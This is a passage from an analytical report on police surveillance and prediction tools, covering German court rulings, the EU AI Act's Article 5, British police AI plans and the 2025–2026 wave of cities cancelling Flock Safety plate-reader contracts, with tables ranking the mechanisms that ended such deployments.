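The ruling was a victory for GFF, but it also showed legislators how to write a law that would survive. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, counts almost three dozen earlier decisions on police information powers in which the court demanded improvements without rejecting the method itself. This ruling set off a wave of new legislation, both in the two states involved in the case and in others.

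Hesse amended its law in 2023 and kept hessenDATA. GFF objects in *Information and resources on automated data analysis* that the new version leaves essential rules to the police, and it filed another complaint in June 2024. North Rhine-Westphalia, which also uses Gotham, rewrote its law in late 2025. The court declined to hear GFF's complaint against that state in February 2026, and police there can still use the software. According to GFF, Bavaria's police ran their version, VeRA, for at least a year before the state gave them a legal basis for it. GFF challenged that law in July 2025. The Bavarian complaint and the new one against Hesse were still pending in 2026.

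Baden-Württemberg, where PRECOBS had produced modest results, had a draft law on automated data analysis by August 2025. The federal government wants similar powers for the Bundeskriminalamt (criminal police) and the Bundespolizei (border police). Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, argues that the drafts do not stop officers from searching everyone's data to find a few suspects. A separate proposal would let criminal investigators use biometric searches and automated analysis. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, criticizes it for setting the threshold too low and not requiring a judge's approval. The Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026), published on October 20, still described the federal powers as planned.

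The ruling probably limited what police can do with Gotham, because states now have to specify which data officers may search and why. It did not reduce the number of police forces using or seeking such software. In the terms used for American cities, the ruling was a repair imposed by a court, and states that wanted the software could use the judgment as a guide for drafting their laws.

### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans

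Unlike the German ruling, the EU's AI Act forbids one use of prediction outright. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 has banned using AI to "assess or predict the risk of a natural person committing a criminal offence" if the assessment is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and gives nationality, address, debts and type of car as examples of characteristics that should not be enough to mark a person as a likely criminal.

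Place-based prediction falls outside the ban because it estimates the risk for an area, not for "a natural person". PRECOBS and PredPol's boxes would therefore be legal. That could change if police used a neighborhood's score to rate the people who live there.

Article 5 also exempts AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, provided the assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". A detective with evidence against a suspect can thus use software to look for that person's links to others. An officer's approval of a score does not meet the exemption without such facts.

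The word "solely" leaves the most room for argument. A police force with a list like Pasco County's could say that its scores reflected actual arrests and that analysts chose the final names. Critics would reply that an old arrest is not evidence of a future crime, and that an analyst who works from the same records adds little. HART, which only advised custody officers, raises the same problem. Until a court interprets the word, police have an incentive to add a little human review to a scoring system and claim that the system is legal.

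Article 5 also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, as Clearview did. It bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, a country must first pass a law allowing it, and police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority.

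The EU AI Act regulates much of what European police use rather than banning it. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, concludes that police data-analysis tools generally count as "high-risk" AI. The Act requires documentation, risk controls and human oversight for such systems, but these duties do not apply yet.

No authority appears to have announced a fine or an order against a police prediction system under Article 5. Fines have been possible since August 2025 and can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, but each country decides whether to allow fines against its own public bodies. The lack of cases may mean that police are complying, that few used prohibited systems to begin with, or that nobody has looked closely.

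### Britain's expansion of police AI

The AI Act does not bind British police, and Britain is expanding their use of AI. In a January 2026 white paper on police reform, the Home Office promised to spend £115 million on AI over three years, including on a national center called Police.AI, and to increase the number of live facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. It argued that automating routine work would let officers spend more time on the street and that facial recognition would help them find wanted people.

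The case for better risk prediction is clearest in domestic abuse. Each British force handles tens of thousands of incidents a year, and officers use a questionnaire called DASH to decide whom to protect first. *Hampshire and Thames Valley Police DARAT*, an entry in the government's register of algorithms, says that DASH is good at gathering information but was never designed to predict harm. The two forces are developing an AI tool to do so and had not used it for real decisions when they published the entry. If they test it properly against DASH, they will have better evidence than most of the American departments had when they deployed their systems.

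In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on AI risk profiling, which it considers discriminatory and a threat to human rights, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026). Oswald and colleagues had proposed a middle course, in which police could try unproven algorithms for a limited time under close supervision but could never use them for some decisions, such as those affecting the right to life or a fair trial.

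*Demand Limits on Police AI*, by the British civil liberties group Liberty, also calls for rules: independent testing before and during use, a named person responsible for every AI-assisted decision, a right for those affected to know about the decision and challenge it, and a regulator to enforce these requirements. It also calls for a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory. Durham's experience suggests that the cost of meeting these requirements could end the use of other tools too.

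## Flock Safety: the contract cancellations of 2025 and 2026

Between 2021 and late August 2026, 214 American cities and counties dropped Flock Safety's license plate readers, 90 of them in August 2026. TechSpot (2026) took these figures from Secure Justice, an Oakland group that has sued the city over plate readers. PRECOBS and HART ended largely because they achieved too little for the effort, whereas the main complaint against Flock was that cities had lost control over who could search records of their drivers' movements. That would have mattered however well the cameras worked. Flock cut more than a third of its staff between October and early December, but many of the cities that left it bought similar cameras from Axon, the body-camera company.

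### How Flock's network works

An officer with only a witness's description of a car can search Flock's records by make, model and color. In Syracuse, New York, the records also included bumper stickers, Central Current reported. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said police can now search Flock's cameras for keywords and people too.

The bigger attraction for police is that Flock connects its customers' cameras. Thousands of agencies in 49 states can search one another's data, according to Fortune (2026). An NPR story, Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026), describes the main parts of the system. A shared search works roughly like this:

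1. Each agency chooses in its settings whether to open its cameras to a few neighbors, to its whole state or to the national network.
2. An officer in another agency enters a plate or a description and gives a reason for the search.
3. The software checks every camera open to that officer and returns the times and places where the vehicle appeared.
4. A log records which agency searched and the reason it gave.

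Police usually run these searches without a warrant. A city can check the log only after a search has happened, and the log shows the real reason for the search only if the officer entered it truthfully.

The logs are easy to misread because one query can cover hundreds of cities. Dayton, Ohio, found about 7,100 immigration-related searches by at least 140 outside agencies. The US Border Patrol ran more than half of those searches. They could have included Dayton's cameras, but the city could not tell how many had found a car there, according to Biometric Update's *LAPD’s withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*.

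Cities also worried about what Flock could do with their records. Los Angeles police signed an agreement in 2023 that let Flock use the data for any purpose, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). Hillsborough, North Carolina, ended its contract in October 2025 because officials thought a clause might let Flock give data to any government or third party if the company had a "good faith belief" that it needed to. In Austin, which paused its plate readers in June 2025 after a one-year pilot, an opponent told Community Impact (2025) that the contract had put the city's data at risk. Flock says its customers own their data and decide who sees it.

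### What turned cities against Flock

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had denied that the company had federal contracts. But in *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) acknowledged "limited pilots" with US Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, and said some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate. He also conceded that Flock had not set up separate permissions for federal users to ensure they complied with local rules. Illinois's secretary of state concluded that the border agency's access had broken state law. Flock disputed that but ended the pilots.

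Federal agents could also ask local police to run searches on their behalf. *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff* (Cox, 2026) traces the controversy to two 404 Media stories from 2025. One revealed that local officers were running searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and the other was about a Texas officer who had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had an abortion. A San Francisco police audit found about 300 searches on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies, in violation of state law, according to *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* (FOX 10 Phoenix).

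Flock responded by blocking immigration-related search terms in states that forbid such searches. It later made officers choose a type of offense from a menu. Susie O'Hara, a council member in Santa Cruz, California, doubted that the menu would help, because an officer could pick a more acceptable offense.

Some cities discovered that they had been sharing far more data than they intended. In Oxnard, California, an audit found that Flock had enabled a nationwide search of the city's data although the police had set their account to prevent it. In Dayton, a police commander had turned on automatic sharing without the city's required reviews and paperwork, and nobody noticed until another officer took over the unit and looked into it in October 2025. Flock's early logs were so limited that the cause of some accidental sharing is "impossible to determine", the company wrote in a post quoted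 by the Los Angeles Times (2026).

Officers also used the network for private purposes, including to spy on spouses and former girlfriends. In July 2026 authorities in Albany, Georgia, arrested five former officers over searches that allegedly had nothing to do with police work. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, faces 100 felony charges. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) reported that an IT employee of the University of Georgia police ran 85 unauthorized searches, some of them about a hit-and-run involving his wife.

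Nobody knows how many officers misuse the system. As evidence that its audit tool works, Flock points out that police are catching more of them. Marlow, a policy lawyer at the ACLU, replies that without knowing the total, nobody can say whether the tool catches 95 percent of these officers or 5 percent. Suspicious-looking searches can also turn out to be legitimate. The sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, flagged 85 of 758 searches for a closer look and then linked some of the 85 to homicides and stolen cars.

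In August 2026 Flock announced that it would cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven and require a case code for every search. The ACLU was unimpressed, because officers had easily evaded the earlier rule requiring them to give a reason for a search. By then about three cities a day were leaving Flock.

### Mountain View and Santa Cruz

Mountain View, California, had the most straightforward reversal. Its police audited their Flock pilot and found that federal and state agencies had used the city's data in violation of city policy. Police chief Mike Canfield turned off all 30 cameras on February 2, 2026. Three weeks later the council voted unanimously to end the contract, according to the City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026). Because the chief had already turned off the cameras, the council did not have to overrule the police.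 The city said it would remove the cameras as soon as possible and did not announce a replacement.

The Santa Cruz city council voted six to one on January 13, 2026, to end its contract with Flock. The city's police wanted to keep their eight Flock cameras, which they said had helped with 26 arrests in about 16 months. But the city had learned that its data had reached Flock's national network without officials' knowledge, and that some California police appeared to be searching it for immigration purposes. Councilmember O'Hara said an ICE agent's killing of Renee Good in Minneapolis, six days before the vote, was a turning point for her.

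The dissenting member, Sonja Brunner, proposed keeping the cameras and sharing data only with nearby counties that had similar policies, but no one seconded the motion. The rest of the council wanted to leave Flock. Santa Cruz Local (2026) reported that members still supported police access to plate readers and left open the possibility of another vendor, to the annoyance of most of the 50 or so residents who spoke.

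Flagstaff, Arizona, had tried a fix like Brunner's. Its police took the city's data out of the state and national networks, shared it with only two local agencies and cut storage from 30 days to 14. Mayor Becky Daggett had hoped that would be enough, but she concluded that residents no longer trusted Flock, and the council ended the contract in December 2025. The same month, San Diego's council kept its Flock cameras after hearing more than 100 speakers over several hours, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025).

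### Denver's move to Axon

Denver had extended its Flock pilot twice without the council's approval. In early 2026 City Auditor Tim O'Brien refused to countersign the Flock contract, citing a liability risk. Days later Mayor Mike Johnston announced that the city would switch to Axon, according to Colorado Politics' *Denver ends contract with license plate camera vendor Flock*. Johnston submitted the new contract to the council, although it was too small to require a vote.

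The terms addressed most of the complaints about Flock:

- Denver owns all the data, and Axon may not use the data to train AI.
- Axon deletes records after 21 days unless police need them for an active investigation.
- Only Denver police can search the system, and Axon has no national network for them to join.
- Axon must follow Colorado's limits on immigration and abortion investigations.
- The city can cancel at any time.

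The city also has fewer than half as many cameras as before. This is an improvement for a driver worried about a search from Texas or by the Border Patrol, so Denver's decision partly fixed the problem as well as replacing the system.

Better privacy terms were not enough for Sarah Parady, one of the six council members who voted no. She wanted a law on surveillance technology in place first. She told Denver7 that the contract let the police and the mayor's administration decide on any expansion (*Denver City Council narrowly approves Axon contract to replace Flock cameras*). She also worried that software that recognizes individual cars might eventually recognize individual people. Axon said its system does no facial matching.

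### Los Angeles: a lapsed agreement and a free pilot

The Los Angeles police announced on July 10, 2026, that they would not renew their Flock agreement, which had expired the month before. The inspector general, whose office had also audited LASER and PredPol, issued a critical review of the department's plate readers the same day.

Flock supplied only part of that system. It had 138 cameras on poles, while Motorola had 160, and about 1,500 patrol cars carried Axon cameras that could read plates. The police department's budget paid for none of the Flock cameras. Homeowners' associations paid for 49 through the Los Angeles Police Foundation, a city council member's district funded 39, and Flock lent 50 after the Palisades fire of January 2025.

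The review mainly criticized the department for having no written agreement with either Axon or Flock on how to protect license plate data. Axon's car cameras collected the data, and police needed Flock's software to search it. The inspector general could not establish how much of the data Flock could see. In 2020, California's state auditor had already told the department to put better data safeguards into its vendor contracts.

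The review also examined alerts from August and September 2025, including 161 that officers had confirmed as correct readings of a listed plate but that investigators found were for cars that were not stolen. These alerts came from Axon's cameras in patrol cars, although The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) blamed Flock for the errors. The likely cause was an out-of-date list of stolen vehicles, a problem that changing vendors would not fix.

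The break with Flock soon looked less final. Four days after the announcement, Police Chief Jim McDonnell told the police commission that plate readers were "very valuable", and the department confirmed that it was negotiating a new deal. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *LAPD was one of Flock Safety’s biggest government customers* that the department wanted to own all the data, stop Flock from passing it on and prevent its use for training AI. Police had lost access to Flock's data, but the company still stored it and would make it available again under a new contract. One council member's office told residents that "LAPD isn't walking away from Flock" (Los Angeles City Council District 13, *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?*, 2026). The two sides still had no deal in September.

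In July, the police commission began requiring public input and a commission vote before any new plate reader contract. It then approved a three-month pilot of Axon cameras on streetlights in the San Fernando Valley. The pilot would cover 30 cameras at no cost to the city, according to MyNewsLA's *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026).

The city council came one vote short of vetoing the pilot. On October 6 it voted ten to four to take over the decision, which delayed the pilot (MyNewsLA, *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts*, 2026). A committee then recommended a veto. On October 27 the full council voted nine to six for the veto, but it needed ten votes, so the pilot went ahead (Rainey, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*, 2026).

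### Florida and Texas

Many of the first cities to leave Flock were liberal college towns. In late August 2026 two Republican governors joined the opposition.

On August 28 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. The Texas Tribune was then about to publish a story revealing that a state agency had secretly taken $30 million from a tax on car insurance to pay for a network of the cameras. On August 31 Florida's transportation department barred license plate readers from state highways. Governor Ron DeSantis had complained days earlier of a "digital AI surveillance state" and said that where people drive is none of the government's business.

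| | Texas | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| What the state barred | State agencies' spending on Flock cameras | License plate readers on state highways |
| Other vendors' cameras | Not covered | Covered |
| City and county cameras on local roads | Not covered | Not covered |

Florida's order is therefore harder to avoid by changing vendors, though it applies only on certain roads. Both orders also influenced local officials they did not bind. El Paso and several smaller Texas cities and counties ended their Flock contracts after Abbott's order. Several Florida sheriffs ended theirs after DeSantis spoke out, and many of them stopped using the cameras on all roads, including those the order does not cover.

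Conservatives and liberals feared partly different uses of the cameras. Catherine Crump, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed to the abortion search in Texas and to reports that federal agents had used the cameras to identify people at a gun show. A network that can find anyone's car can be used against either group. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into how Flock collects and shares data.

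But the August surge began before either governor's order. Secure Justice had already counted 90 cancellations for the month when its director, Brian Hofer, spoke of the "first almost eight months" of the year, so most of them probably came before the orders. People also protested that month outside Flock's annual conference in Atlanta, where the city's Democratic mayor ordered a 30-day review of its cameras.

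### How many places left

Published counts of the cancellations range from about 23 to 214. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* uses the broadest definition of a cancellation. The Washington Examiner's *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states* (2026) counted only cancellations by city councils since the start of 2026. Biometric Update collected three more figures, from The Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and DeFlock, an activist project that maps the cameras.

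| Source of the count | Period | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Justice | 2021 to late August 2026 | Terminations, suspensions and non-renewals by cities, counties, sheriffs and institutions | 214 |
| DeFlock | From August 2021 | Cities that canceled, deactivated or banned the cameras | 68 |
| Financial Times | Reported in March 2026 | Cities that deactivated or rejected them | 53 |
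| Wall Street Journal | From early 2025 | Cities and counties that canceled or rejected them | About 50 |
| NPR | January 2025 to February 2026 | Places that deactivated the cameras or canceled | At least 30 |
| Washington Examiner | From January 2026 | City councils that voted to cancel, reject, deactivate or not renew | About 23 |

Much of the gap comes from timing. Secure Justice attributed 165 of its 214 cases to 2026, leaving 49 for the previous five years, so its total at the start of the year was close to the 53 that the Financial Times reported in March. In August, 90 new cases raised the total from 124 to 214, an increase of almost three-quarters.

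Definitions explain some of the remaining difference between the counts. Secure Justice includes sheriffs and institutions, which the city-only counts omit. The Wall Street Journal and others included places that rejected Flock without ever having its cameras, which is closer to a pre-emptive ban than to a reversal. Secure Justice also campaigns against Flock, and volunteers maintain its list, though each entry cites a source.

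None of these totals shows how many places gave up plate readers, because some, including Denver and Los Angeles, left Flock but still use the technology. Secure Justice generally dates a case from the vote or announcement, which can come well before the cameras are turned off.

### What the backlash cost Flock

In August Flock said it had gained about ten new city customers in 2026 for every one that did not renew. If it lost the 165 that Secure Justice counted, it must have gained about 1,650, which seems unlikely because that is roughly a third of the 5,000 or so communities that use its products. Flock may have counted only cities that let a contract expire, leaving out counties, suspensions and early terminations. If there were 40 such cities, for example, the claim would require only 400 new customers. Flock did not publish the number of customers gained or the number that did not renew,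 so outsiders cannot check the ratio.

Flock's finances looked strong in the spring and much worse by the end of the year. Investors valued the company at $8.4 billion in April 2026, after Santa Cruz, Mountain View and Denver had all left. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reports that the company had about 1,600 employees until October, when voluntary departures reduced the staff by 18 percent. On December 2 it cut another 391 of its 1,409 jobs. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since 18 percent off 1,600 leaves about 1,300. Whichever figure is right, Flock lost more than a third of its workforce in about two months.

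The cancellations in Secure Justice's August count are too few to explain cuts of that size directly. If 214 customers left and 5,000 remain, Flock lost about 4 percent of its customers. Even if those 214 had each paid three times the average, they would have supplied only about 11 percent of customer revenue. The loss is larger than the count shows, because more places left in the fall, after it ended.

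Hofer argues that each departure also makes the network less useful to the agencies that stay. One way to estimate this effect is to count the possible searches from one agency into another's camera data. If n agencies all share with one another, each can search n − 1 others, for a total of n × (n − 1). Going from 5,214 agencies to 5,000 reduces that total by about 8 percent, twice the share of customers lost. The reduction is still modest, and new customers would offset it.

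Flock blamed its job cuts on slower growth than it had expected, which is plausible. A young company with a high valuation hires for the sales it expects to make, so it may have to cut jobs even if its revenue is still rising. But public opposition could have contributed to the slower growth. Flock loses a sale when a police chief decides not to propose its cameras because of the controversy, and counts of cancellations don't include these lost sales. Langley and Paige Todd, Flock's chief people officer, told staff that some of the year's difficulties affected the whole industry and some were specific to Flock.

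The controversy as a whole therefore probably hurt Flock much more than the canceled contracts did, but we can't tell how much without the company's sales figures. The timing is consistent with this, since the worst news came after the summer surge, but Flock may also have hired too fast.

### Why police wanted to keep the cameras

Denver has published the most detailed case for plate readers. The mayor's office said the Flock cameras had helped police recover 446 stolen vehicles, make 528 arrests and seize 63 firearms since the summer of 2024. In 2025 the cameras contributed to 16 homicide investigations, more than 40 percent of the city's total, and to 32 investigations of non-fatal shootings. Police Chief Ron Thomas said that in some serious crimes, police would have had almost no evidence to identify the offender without the cameras.

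This is more persuasive than the evidence for most of the prediction software that police gave up. A record of a particular car near a murder scene is obviously useful, and a detective can check it against other evidence. Still, "contributed to" may mean anything from providing the decisive lead to being part of a routine search. Denver's smaller Axon network could provide a rough test. If stolen-car recoveries and homicide clearances don't fall with fewer than half the cameras, many of the old ones were adding little.

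In Los Angeles, alerts from the cameras in patrol cars led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles and to 74 arrests over two months. The 161 mistaken alerts in the same period amounted to about one for every two cars recovered. These mistakes can be dangerous. In 46 of the 68 stops that ended in an arrest, officers used "high-risk" tactics, which generally means drawing their guns and ordering people out of the car. The inspector general warned that the data were incomplete, partly because the software recorded "no action taken" whenever an officer did not choose an outcome.

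Flock claims that its technology is instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crimes in the United States. According to Security Informed's *Flock Safety*, the figure comes from the company's own study, which academics from two Texas universities oversaw. The estimate deserves caution because Flock sells the technology.

Most officials who voted against Flock did not dispute that the cameras help police, so they were still open to an offer of the same kind of camera without the national network.

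### Replacements and leftovers

Axon made that offer to several cities. It already supplies body cameras and Tasers to many police departments, so it can add plate readers for existing customers. Syracuse's council voted seven to one to replace its 13 Flock readers with Axon's. Reno, Nevada, approved an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement in October 2026 that includes plate readers (Heath, 2026, *Flock is out in Reno*). In December, Fresno, California, also chose Axon despite residents' objections (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*). Cleveland's council expects to vote on an Axon deal on December 7 (Lewis, 2026, *Cleveland nears deal for new license plate cameras with guardrails*).

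Some of these arrangements begin with free equipment, as the Los Angeles pilot did. Tempe, Arizona, accepted three Axon license plate readers at no cost for 60 days, according to ABC15's *Tempe tests Axon license plate readers amid Flock backlash*.

Not every city bought a replacement at once. Fort Collins, Colorado, voted six to one in June 2026 to cancel its contract, stop collecting data and take the cameras down (Baker, 2026, *Fort Collins drops Flock surveillance, directs data collection to stop*). But a council that wants cameras gone may have trouble getting them removed. Evanston, Illinois, turned off its 19 Flock cameras in August 2025 and gave notice that it was ending the contract. Some of the cameras came down, but residents then saw them back up. The city said Flock had reinstalled them without permission and sent the company a cease-and-desist order. Flock said the cameras were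 inactive, but it left the last two up until March 2026, when a local news organization asked about them. In Dayton, city workers covered the cameras with black trash bags because residents could not tell whether they were recording.

Flock also sells to businesses, schools and homeowners' associations, whose contracts a city council cannot cancel. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that police had run immigration-related searches on cameras owned by public schools. Flock denies that it allows such indirect access.

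Flock is also moving into other products, such as drones that police send to emergencies ahead of officers. Langley said drones accounted for just under half of the company's "forward-looking revenue", according to TechRadar's *Flock CEO says drones are 'probably our fastest growing business'*. Florida's highway order does not cover drones, and a city that cancels its plate readers can still buy them.

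## Which mechanisms ended deployments, and for how long

Police themselves gave up most of the prediction systems in these cases, usually after years of use with no proof of a benefit. But they wanted to keep New Orleans's face searches, Chicago's gunshot sensors and most of the Flock cameras, so elected officials generally had to overrule them to end those deployments. The officials' decisions have been harder to sustain than the ones police made themselves.

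The table lists systems that went out of use first, then systems that stayed in use under new rules, then sales pauses, and then pre-emptive bans. "Years in use" runs from the first known use to the end of use.

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | Form of decision | Years in use | Replacement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASER, Los Angeles | Campaign and audit | Police chief | Memo | 7.5 | Ordinary crime analysis | No known revival |
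| PredPol, Los Angeles | Budget, lack of proven benefit, campaign | Police department | Administrative | 8.5 | Ordinary crime analysis | No known revival |
| PredPol, Santa Cruz | New chief's doubts | Police chief, then council | Moratorium, then law | 6 | None known | Ban in force |
| Strategic Subject List, Chicago | End of federal grant | Police department | Administrative | 7 | Home visits without scores | No known revival |
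| Hot spot pilot, Pittsburgh | End of funding | Mayor, then council | Lapse, then law | 3 | None known | No known restart |
| "Prolific offender" visits, Pasco County | Press investigation and lawsuit | Sheriff | Policy change, then settlement | At least 7 | "Focused offenders" program | Settlement enforceable in court |
| ShotSpotter, Chicago | Election | Mayor | Non-renewal | At least 3 | None yet | City must award a new contract or explain the delay by December 18 |
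| Palantir, New Orleans | Press exposure | Mayor | Lapse | 6 | None known | Ban on prediction appears to be in force |
| Face searches, New Orleans | Campaign | Council | Law | At least 2 | Private camera network | Ban repealed in 2022 |
| PRECOBS, Baden-Württemberg | Weak results, fewer burglaries | State police | End of trial | 3 | None known | No known revival |
| HART, Durham | Cost of updates | Police force | Administrative | 4 | None known | No known revival |
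| Flock, Denver | Data sharing | Mayor | Lapse | 2 | Axon cameras | Plate readers in use |
| Flock, Santa Cruz | Data sharing | Council | Contract vote | At least 1 | None known | Cameras ended |
| Flock, Mountain View | Police audit | Police chief, then council | Shutdown, then vote | Pilot only | None announced | Cameras ended |
| Flock, Los Angeles | Expired agreement, data concerns | Police department | Non-renewal | 3 | Axon pilot | No new deal as of September |
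| Face searches, Detroit | Wrongful arrest and lawsuit | City and plaintiff | Settlement | Not ended | None | In use, but rarely |
| Palantir's Gotham, Hesse | Lawsuit | Constitutional court | Ruling | Not ended | None | In use under a new law |
| Face recognition sales by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft | George Floyd protests | The companies | Voluntary limits | Not applicable | Specialist vendors | Amazon and Microsoft limits last confirmed in 2024 |
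| Prediction, Oakland | Privacy commission's proposal | Council | Law | Not in use | None | Ban in force |
| Face recognition, San Francisco | Concern about surveillance | Board of Supervisors | Law | Not in use | Some searches by other agencies | Ban in force, with exemptions |
| Some person-based prediction, European Union | Presumption of innocence | EU lawmakers | Law | None known | None | Ban in force |

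### Ranking the mechanisms

The list below ranks mechanisms by how many deployments each ended mostly on its own, meaning that no other listed mechanism clearly pushed the decision-maker the same way. Each rank rests on a handful of cases at most, so neighboring mechanisms could easily swap places.

| Mechanism | Ended mostly on its own | Helped to end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lost funding or running costs | Chicago's list, Pittsburgh's pilot, HART | PredPol in Los Angeles |
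| 2. Audits and evaluations | PRECOBS, Flock in Mountain View | LASER and PredPol in Los Angeles |
| 3. Press exposure | Palantir in New Orleans | Pasco's visits, many Flock contracts |
| 4. Elections | ShotSpotter in Chicago | None |
| 5. Council votes | None | Face searches in New Orleans, Flock in Santa Cruz and other cities |
| 6. Campaigns | None | LASER and PredPol in Los Angeles, face searches in New Orleans, many Flock contracts |
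| 7. Lawsuits | None | Pasco's visits |
| 8. Vendor self-restraint | None | None |

Lost funding comes first because nobody has to be persuaded. But it ended only systems that no one would pay to keep, and it is unlikely to end one that police value, especially when the vendor can waive the price, as Axon did for its pilot in Los Angeles.

Council votes matter more than their fifth-place ranking suggests. Councils rarely act until someone tells them about a problem, so no ending is credited to a council alone. But councils in New Orleans and Santa Cruz took tools away from police who objected, which no audit did without help. Chicago kept its list for three years after RAND's evaluation, and Oakland's council approved hundreds of plate readers after the city's privacy commission had exposed violations. Auditors, reporters and campaigners can give officials a reason to end a system, but they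 still need someone with power over the contract, the budget or the law to end it.

Public hearings don't give residents the power to end a deployment. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) analyzes 22 documents about public AI systems in Detroit, Oakland and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. It argues that agencies record comments that fit their forms and filter out demands not to use a system at all. In Detroit, officials fully documented the public's participation but changed nothing. Oakland, with its surveillance ordinance, was a partial exception. The study relies on documents, so it is better evidence of how agencies recorded objections than of why officials rejected them.

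Lawsuits rank low because they mostly changed how police used a system. Lawsuits in Pasco County and Detroit did produce promises that a judge can enforce. Voluntary limits by vendors rank last because other companies were already supplying police with face-matching technology when IBM, Amazon and Microsoft pulled back.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a wider study, gives a partial check on this order. It found 61 cases of governments cancelling or pausing automated systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, 32 of them in policing and law. The researchers asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. In 31 cases, agencies had dropped the system after putting it into use, in nine after a pilot and in three during development. The other 18 were pre-emptive bans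 or moratoria, though police in some of those places may already have tried the technology.

| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| Official doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical press investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
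| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| A company's decision to withdraw the system | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system, so combinations of factors were normal beyond policing too. Company decisions are again the least common factor. Doubts about effectiveness are the most common, which fits the high ranking of audits and evaluations. The study has no category for lost funding, so it cannot confirm that lost funding ranks first.

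The figure for legal action overstates the power of lawsuits, because nine of the 19 cases were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing. Ten of the 19 concerned policing and law, so if that group includes all nine bans, it includes only one other legal action. Six concerned welfare. People who lose a benefit know it and can sue, but people usually don't know when a forecast has sent extra patrols to their street.

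Systems outside policing have also kept running long after their faults were exposed. Australia's "robodebt" system wrongly told thousands of people they had been overpaid benefits. It ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

### The six phases of abandonment

Johnson and colleagues, whose account of Pittsburgh's pilot is part of a larger study, examined 40 campaigns against algorithms in fields such as health care, hiring and policing. Twenty-four of the systems had been abandoned by the time they wrote. They divide the process into six phases:

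1. **Discovery.** People learn that a system exists or that it causes harm.
2. **Diagnosis.** Critics gather evidence, either by testing the system's output or by finding out how officials designed and chose it.
3. **Dissemination.** They take the evidence to the public through protests, social media or the press.
4. **Dialogue.** The owner answers the criticism in court, at a hearing or online.
5. **Decision.** The owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it, or a court or legislature forces it out.
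6. **Death.** The system ends, and people may seek redress for its past decisions. Its data, code or staff may move to another product.

A campaign can skip or repeat phases. In Los Angeles, campaigners diagnosed LASER's problems, the police suspended the offender list, and the inspector general then made a second diagnosis.

Most of the 24 systems ended because their owners chose to drop them. They could do so quickly once the criticism was public. Oregon's child welfare agency halted a four-year pilot of a risk prediction tool two weeks after an Associated Press story. Courts and regulators took much longer to end a system, often several years, and the Pasco County lawsuit was typical. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care an algorithm had cut worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement.

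Johnson and colleagues also found that owners dropped stand-alone systems more easily than systems that other work depended on. This helps explain the difference between PredPol and plate readers. Officers could stop looking at PredPol's map without changing anything else, but detectives who build cases from plate searches would have to change how they work if they lost the readers.

The figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns, because the researchers chose well-documented cases and counted a system as abandoned if even one place had dropped it. PredPol counted as abandoned although many other police departments had kept it.

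### How long the endings lasted

A law is harder to undo than a police chief's memo, but whether a tool came back has depended more on police demand for it than on how its use was ended. Police in Los Angeles, Chicago, Durham and Baden-Württemberg ended prediction systems by internal decision and could have brought them back at any time. Six to eight years later, none is known to have done so. New Orleans and Virginia passed laws against facial recognition searches, but police wanted to use them, and lawmakers lifted the restrictions after 19 and 12 months, respectively.

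A law can survive despite demand for the technology it bans. San Francisco's face recognition ban has been weakened, but it is still in force after more than seven years. Chicago's mayor kept ShotSpotter off for two years without a law, but the council is now pressing for a replacement.

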